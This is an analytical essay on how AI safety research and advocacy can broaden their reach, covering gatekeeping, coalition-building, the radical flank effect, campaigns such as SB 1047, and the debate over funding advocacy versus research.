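Even if an open call collects ideas from 10,000 people, the same few judges may still choose what they would have chosen without it. Critics who want a more varied community can reasonably ask what new contributors add if the editors, mentors and grantmakers stay the same. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people.

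Judges can influence which ideas people submit as well as which are selected. Park, Piezunka and Dahlander (2024) argue that contributors infer what an organisation wants from its past choices, and that those whose ideas do not fit tend to stop submitting. ScienMag's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* (2024) describes the data as 1.44 million ideas for improving the websites of organisations that publicly announced which ideas they had chosen. Organisations that chose more consistently tended to favour similar ideas, and over time contributors adjusted their proposals to match.

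After a few rounds, the judges may truthfully say that nobody sends them anything unusual. This undermines the benefit of a larger pool, because 1,000 submissions that repeat the same ten ideas offer no more choice than ten. The problem is also hard for the judges to notice, since the people who would have sent something different have already left.

Silence discourages contributors too. Dahlander and Piezunka found in *Open to suggestions* that organisations' attempts to attract ideas from outsiders are likely to "wither and die". They argue that an organisation can get more suggestions by first putting forward its own ideas for outsiders to discuss. An AI governance institute could do this by publishing three half-finished proposals with specific questions about them, which would give newcomers more to respond to than a general invitation.

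Without gatekeepers, ideas would still get unequal attention, because nobody can read 10,000 submissions and most people would read authors they had heard of. Having several gatekeepers with different backgrounds would probably help more than removing them. Suppose any one funder has a 10% chance of supporting a good but unfamiliar proposal. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 41%, but it stays at 10% if all five follow the same adviser.

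More funders also give bad proposals more chances to be funded. A proposal with a 2% chance at each of five independent funders would have nearly a 10% chance of being funded by at least one. A bad research project would probably just waste a grant, which is acceptable if good ideas are worth much more than bad ones cost. But if a project could do serious harm, such as by publishing details of a dangerous capability, funders would have reason to consult one another before backing it, because it could go ahead if just one of them approved it by mistake.

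A funder acting alone can get some of the same benefit by setting aside part of its budget for proposals on which its reviewers disagree. If a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest, an idea that one reviewer loves and another thinks hopeless may be a better bet than one that both think fairly good, though it is a worse bet if the aim is to avoid failures. For this to work, the reviewers have to come from different fields and score each proposal independently.

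## Breadth in public advocacy

A few excellent papers can justify a research group, but a campaign also needs many supporters. Legislators want to know who those supporters are as well as how many there are.

The sociologist Charles Tilly thought movements gain influence by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, apply his idea to a British climate group and add that a movement cannot control how the press and politicians present these qualities. Growing in numbers also makes unity harder to maintain, because each new ally adds supporters who may want something different.

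Who joins can matter as much as how many people join. Suppose a bill needs six votes on a committee of eleven. A research institute can persuade two members who follow technology, a nurses' union can persuade three others, and a network of churches can persuade two more, for a total of seven. If a second research institute joined instead of the churches, it would probably persuade the same two members as the first, and the bill would fail with five votes.

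Repetition is useful in public advocacy, though it is often wasteful in research. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that officials start to take a problem seriously when several people raise it independently. It cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the better methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, so one meeting with a minister's adviser is unlikely to achieve much. Companies can arrange many more meetings. Of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

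Allies also bring audiences. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator had 1.6 million. But few viewers become supporters who will turn up in person. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes a London protest with 300 participants as the largest on AI safety so far.

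### What an ally costs

A coalition can ask only for what its members all accept, so its list of demands tends to shrink as it grows. Suppose a campaign starts with ten possible demands, and each organisation accepts any given demand with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Organisations in the coalition | Demands that all of them accept, on average |
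|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.1 |

Organisations choose allies who already agree with them, and they bargain over what to support. A union might support licensing for AI models if the campaign also backs notice periods for workers whom AI replaces. Such bargains help a campaign keep more supporters, but they also give opponents of notice periods a reason to oppose licensing.

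A coalition can avoid losing signatories by making its wording vaguer. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. The submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because its drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole document. The think tank CeSIA, whose head wrote the article, spent two weeks asking the coalition to name specific risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

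The drafters' decision was reasonable if the letter was meant to get a meeting. But an official who agrees to prevent "unacceptable risks" has not agreed that losing control of an AI system is one of them, and may never hear the argument that it is. CeSIA's head also counted words in all 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI. About a third contained "cyber", 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". The count missed submissions that expressed the same worry in other words, and a reader found that about 7% raised something like loss of control. Even so, over 200 submissions called for red lines, so the phrase is much more popular than the concern CeSIA uses it to express.

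A broad coalition can still make a precise demand if it makes only one. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons got hundreds of organisations to ask for a ban and won a Nobel Peace Prize. Its members could keep their different views on deterrence, energy and foreign policy because they only had to agree on the ban.

Campaigners must also decide whether to base their public case on the danger that worries them most. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, which Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. Of the AI harms participants read about, human extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. This suggests starting with jobs or children, which would also make it easier to find allies. But a supporter who joined because of jobs may be satisfied by a retraining scheme, and officials who adopt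 a law without understanding its purpose will find it easier to abandon when it becomes inconvenient.

In *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Key (2025) names technical researchers, labour groups and environmentalists as factions that would be hard to unite behind one objective. An environmentalist may want fewer data centres regardless of what runs in them, while many safety researchers want companies to keep building data centres but test their models better. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht opposes the turn towards popular pressure, which he thinks is gaining support because the field has had few recent policy wins.

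### The radical flank effect

Coalitions do not choose everyone who speaks for their cause. The radical flank effect is how a movement's more radical groups affect support for its moderate ones. It is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, found evidence for a positive effect in donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, as Waging Nonviolence (2022) recounts.

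Historical evidence of this kind cannot easily show whether radical tactics cause moderates' success or result from it. A radical group may adopt extreme tactics because moderates are already attracting all the money and attention. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, therefore ran two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in all.

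Participants first read about one group, whose demands and tactics varied at random. In the climate experiment, this group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either held peaceful marches or damaged companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

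In one experiment, radical tactics by one group raised average support for a more moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. Another experiment, on animal rights, found an effect of about the same relative size, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The radicals' tactics there reduced their own support by about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates.

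Radical demands had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. AI governance campaigners sometimes argue that calling for a complete ban makes licensing look sensible. The experiments offer little evidence for that argument, though they measured support for organisations and did not ask people to compare a ban with licensing.

The design probably favoured a positive effect, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which invites comparison, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same, as political opponents routinely do. The public may also confuse organisations it has barely heard of, so a movement as small as AI safety should expect to benefit less from contrast than one whose moderates are famous.

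Other evidence is mostly consistent with a small positive effect for moderates and a negative one for radicals. Dasch and colleagues found both effects in *The Radical Flank* (2024), and also found that support depended on how much people already sympathised with the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies in Australia and Britain in which extreme protests put people off the activists but did not reduce support for the wider climate movement.

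According to Berglund and colleagues, surveys around real protests show a much weaker effect than experiments do. After the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London, support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. But people with little sympathy for moderate climate groups tended to become less supportive of climate policies as they heard more about the protests. Average support can therefore rise slightly while opinion becomes more polarised, which would be especially harmful to a bill that needs votes from both parties.

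Just Stop Oil also shows that small protests can get more attention than large ones. In April 2023, a peaceful climate march in London attracted between 100 and 1,000 times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but the group's small, disruptive actions that month got more press coverage. Much of that coverage was about crime and disorder, and 31% of the Daily Mail's printed articles about the group contained an insult such as "clowns" or "zealots". Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against climate policy, but that its effects on support for climate activism and on repression of protest are less clear.

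AI safety has a radical flank too. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that Stop AI's founders formed the group because they wanted to take illegal direct action and PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. Police arrested three Stop AI members in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had purportedly made. Transformer reported that both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. It made sense for them to do so quickly, because moderates benefit from the contrast with radicals only if people can tell the groups apart.

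### Four campaigns

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* claims that almost no major AI safety organisation has worked on building coalitions. Four campaigns since 2024 suggest that this is too harsh.

The first was for SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a very large model to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. Its sponsors were the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Other supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies.

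The bill was about disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, so it did little about biased software, lost jobs or imitations of actors' voices. SAG-AFTRA sought protections against imitations through separate bills, which became law that September. Supporting separate bills may be a better way to keep an ally than adding its demands to an already controversial one.

Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator from the bill and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, partly to meet objections from the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress still opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not they were used for anything risky. In 2025 he signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety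 frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but does not require outside audits.

The narrower demands probably helped the new bill become law, but Newsom had also received advice from an expert group in the meantime, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The 2024 coalition was broad enough to get a strong bill through the legislature but not to overcome the governor's objections. It may still have made the weaker law possible by bringing the subject to his attention.

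The campaign against federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, brought together people who agreed on little else. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, unions, musicians, AI safety organisations and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. They all wanted Congress to delete the clause, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

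This coalition did not have to agree on what states should regulate or what a federal law should contain instead. A musician could defend Tennessee's law against imitating voices while a safety researcher defended California's rules on large models. Uniting people against a proposal is much easier than uniting them behind one. Breadth was not the only reason the campaign succeeded, though, since senators who care little about AI may still dislike taking powers from their own states.

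The victory was also less final than the vote suggests. Supporters of preemption tried again later in 2025 but failed to attach it to a defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the dispute continued into 2026. A coalition whose only demand is to delete a clause has to regroup whenever someone writes a new one, and has no shared proposal to offer if legislators ask for an alternative.

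In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a more ambitious statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Bannon signed, as did the former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and hundreds of other public figures. More than 100,000 people later added their names.

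These signatories would be unlikely to agree on a bill, and signing the statement did not require them to. The statement did not specify who would enforce the prohibition, how an inspector would recognise work on superintelligence, or how much scientific agreement would be enough. These gaps allowed both Bannon and Rice to sign, but legislators cannot simply turn the statement into law without filling them. No government with a leading AI industry has adopted the prohibition. The statement did show politicians that the idea had respectable supporters on both the left and the right, which was probably as much as a short text could do.

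The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* drew its authority from a single industry. More than 1,100 AI company employees had signed it by the time it came out, about ten times as many as had publicly supported SB 1047. Employees know the technology well and may risk their careers by criticising their employers, so even a few hundred of them can be persuasive. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* recommends recruiting them because company leaders have exceptional access to heads of government, and employees can influence what those leaders say to them.

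A coalition of 1,100 employees is still narrow. Their participation is good evidence that people close to the work are worried, but it gives a legislator almost no evidence of how voters would react to higher prices or fewer data-centre jobs. Their employers may also benefit from rules that slow down rivals. A nurses' union has neither their knowledge nor their possible conflict of interest, so a campaign would do better with both groups than with twice as many people from either one.

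### Whether to fund more advocacy

The dispute over how much of the field's money should go to campaigns sharpened in 2025. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. After its usual donors declined to continue funding it, he announced in *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* that it would close within 30 days without new funding. In the rest of the series, which he summarises in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argues that AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate and that this ratio is backwards.

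He counted 202.5 full-time equivalents in research and 55.75 in advocacy in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He worked from job titles and left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Including 64 researchers at three British organisations, whose work is often relevant to America, would raise it to 4.8. Research has more staff than advocacy in each case, but the right ratio can't be determined from these counts.

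Green-Lowe treats the value of the field's work as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the strength of its advocacy. If quality grows in proportion to the number of researchers, and strength in proportion to the number of advocates, an equal split would produce about 48% more value than the split he found, which was 3.6 researchers per advocate. More generally, if quality grows with the number of researchers to the power *α*, and strength with the number of advocates to the power *β*, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is *α* to *β*. A ratio of 3.6 is therefore best only if extra people improve research much more than they improve advocacy, which seems doubtful for a field that already has many unused proposals.

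But power is valuable only if the policy is good. Suppose, again for illustration, that a policy has a 70% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 points of harm, so it is worth 1 point on average. Doubling the power behind it would make it worth 2, whereas research that raised the chance of a good result to 80% would make it worth 4. If that chance were already 95%, the policy would be worth 8.5 points. Doubling the power behind it would then add 8.5, while raising the chance to 100% would add only 1.5. Much of the dispute is therefore about how confident people should be in the policies they already have.

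In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now (Post 4 of 7 on AI Governance)*, Green-Lowe says advocates should be very confident that some regulation is needed. He would require companies to consult someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before they release a billion-dollar model, which he thinks is clearly better than letting a chief executive decide alone. His argument for some regulation is convincing, but a particular law can still be worse than none. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the White House, fears that hasty laws would lock in bad rules and doubts that the American government would use new powers well. He also thinks catastrophe is less likely than Green-Lowe does, and anyone who shares that view has more reason to wait.

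Readers of the post worried more about partisanship. One argued that offering technical proposals to the Biden administration had seemed sensible, but that its adoption of some of them was enough to make Republicans oppose a previously neutral cause. Green-Lowe replied that Republican opposition was weaker than it looked. He also thought the advocates had made an avoidable mistake, because an executive order needs no support from the other party. He advises backing only bills with sponsors from both parties. This would reduce the risk of a backlash but, as is usual in broad coalitions, would give the less willing party a veto over the campaign's demands.

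CAIP closed later that year. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, by a former member of its staff, blames both the organisation and its funders. CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lost two founding members over disagreements about direction. The article also argues that funders set too high a standard for advocacy, which receives less than 3% of AI safety funding, and that they employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. Funders had reason to be cautious, since a clumsy campaign can turn a party against the cause.

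CAIP's closure is a poor test of advocacy because the group was preparing for a moment when Congress would want to act, and it ran out of money first. Its staff had held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff over two years, and three offices had accepted its changes to draft bills, but the same article says nobody really knows how much difference it made. ControlAI's work in Canada is more encouraging. One employee there brought together members of parliament from several parties and prompted hearings on superintelligence, although this is a single case and the hearings may not lead to laws.

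Opinion in the field seems to be moving towards Green-Lowe's view. In 2022, when a forum post urged people to move from technical research into buying time, the common reply was that outreach backfires when done badly, and that the people making the move would do it badly. In a February 2026 survey, leaders in AI safety named advocacy, policy and governance as top priorities. But the case for political will has lost some support, because Greenblatt has raised his estimate of the risk of a takeover under a strong international agreement from about 7% to about 19%. That is still far below the 45% he gives for the world's present course.

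People who agree that the field needs more advocates may still not want researchers to become advocates. One of Green-Lowe's readers pointed out that few people are good at both technical work and advocacy. A researcher who dislikes meeting strangers, for example, would probably be a poor lobbyist. Recruiting experienced campaigners from other movements would raise the ratio of advocates to researchers faster.

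### Credibility and the donor network

Campaigning may also make researchers less believable. If a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, a warning from an institute that raises the alarm about 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones should increase that estimate to about 66%. A warning from an institute that raises the alarm about 99% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones should increase it from 30% to only 32%. An institute that campaigns won't necessarily raise the alarm about so many safe models, but a legislator who expects it to will ignore its warnings anyway.

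The head of CeSIA feels this pressure. Officials invite his organisation to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they see it as serious, and he thinks institutions limit the influence of organisations that only advocate. But silence can damage credibility as well. He says almost all the think tanks whose members freely discuss extinction with him in private are vaguer in public. If a journalist discovers the difference, even their honest technical advice may seem intended to hide their real concerns.

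In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on technology policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said that a small circle of wealthy donors was drawing attention to speculative disasters and away from the harms AI was already causing. Some people in the circle favoured licensing rules, which the critics suspected would protect leading AI companies, to which the circle had ties.

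Horizon says that it takes no side on policy, and that the offices choose their fellows and direct their work. This largely answers the charge that a donor instructs the fellows. It does not fully answer the worry about selection, because a programme that mostly attracts people with similar views would influence an office without telling anyone what to say. Defenders can also fairly point out that Congress has long relied on outside fellowships for scientific expertise and that AI companies have far more lobbyists, but neither fact makes the network broader.

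The criticism has done less damage than it might have. According to *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, the press first portrayed such organisations as naive or corrupt projects of self-interested billionaires, and later as defenders of the public against the AI companies. A former CAIP employee credits CAIP and others for the change. The public fight over SB 1047 may also have helped, since it is hard to accuse a group of serving the AI companies when most of those companies are lobbying against a bill it supports.

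Recruiting more donors would address the criticism better than describing the existing ones differently. A campaign that gets most of its money from thousands of members can show whom it represents, and legislators can check. In this respect, a larger campaign can also be more independent. But building such a membership is slow, and PauseAI, which comes closest to having one, expected its funds to run out in October 2026.

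### Separate organisations and rules of entry

American tax law encourages a division between research and advocacy. Donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, but not to organisations whose main activity is advocacy. Foundations, company matching schemes and many donors' charitable accounts often cannot give to advocacy organisations at all, which makes about 38% of American giving unavailable to them, according to CAIP's former employee. A charity that spends too much on lobbying can lose its status. Separate organisations for research and advocacy are therefore partly a legal convenience, but breadth is also a good reason to have them.

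A campaign should be easy to join. People who support its demand and agree to its rules of conduct don't need to know how companies train a model, just as members of a cancer charity don't need to understand cell biology. But the campaign needs to be strict about tactics, as PauseAI was with the founders of Stop AI, because one member's violence can damage everyone else. A research group, by contrast, can admit people who reject its favourite policy, and should sometimes seek them out, but it has to judge whether their work is good and protect its standards of discussion.

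Combining research and campaigning in one organisation makes it harder to apply the rules suited to each. If members vote on what the organisation publishes, popular conclusions will have an advantage over true ones. Requiring researchers to approve all campaign material will fill it with qualifications and delay it until after the vote it was meant to influence.

Separating research from advocacy also has drawbacks. Researchers who never meet legislators tend to answer questions that nobody in government is asking, and Green-Lowe thinks much of the field's research is already too abstract to help anyone draft a law. Campaigners may keep demanding a rule that no longer fits the technology if they have no contact with researchers. A few people who know both fields could take questions to researchers and bring back findings, as the amplifiers whom MATS describes already do inside organisations.

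A separate name for a campaign will not persuade critics that a research institute is independent of it if the same donor funds both and the same people sit on both boards. The institute could show its independence by publishing which of the campaign's claims its evidence supports and which it does not, including when the campaign is about to win.
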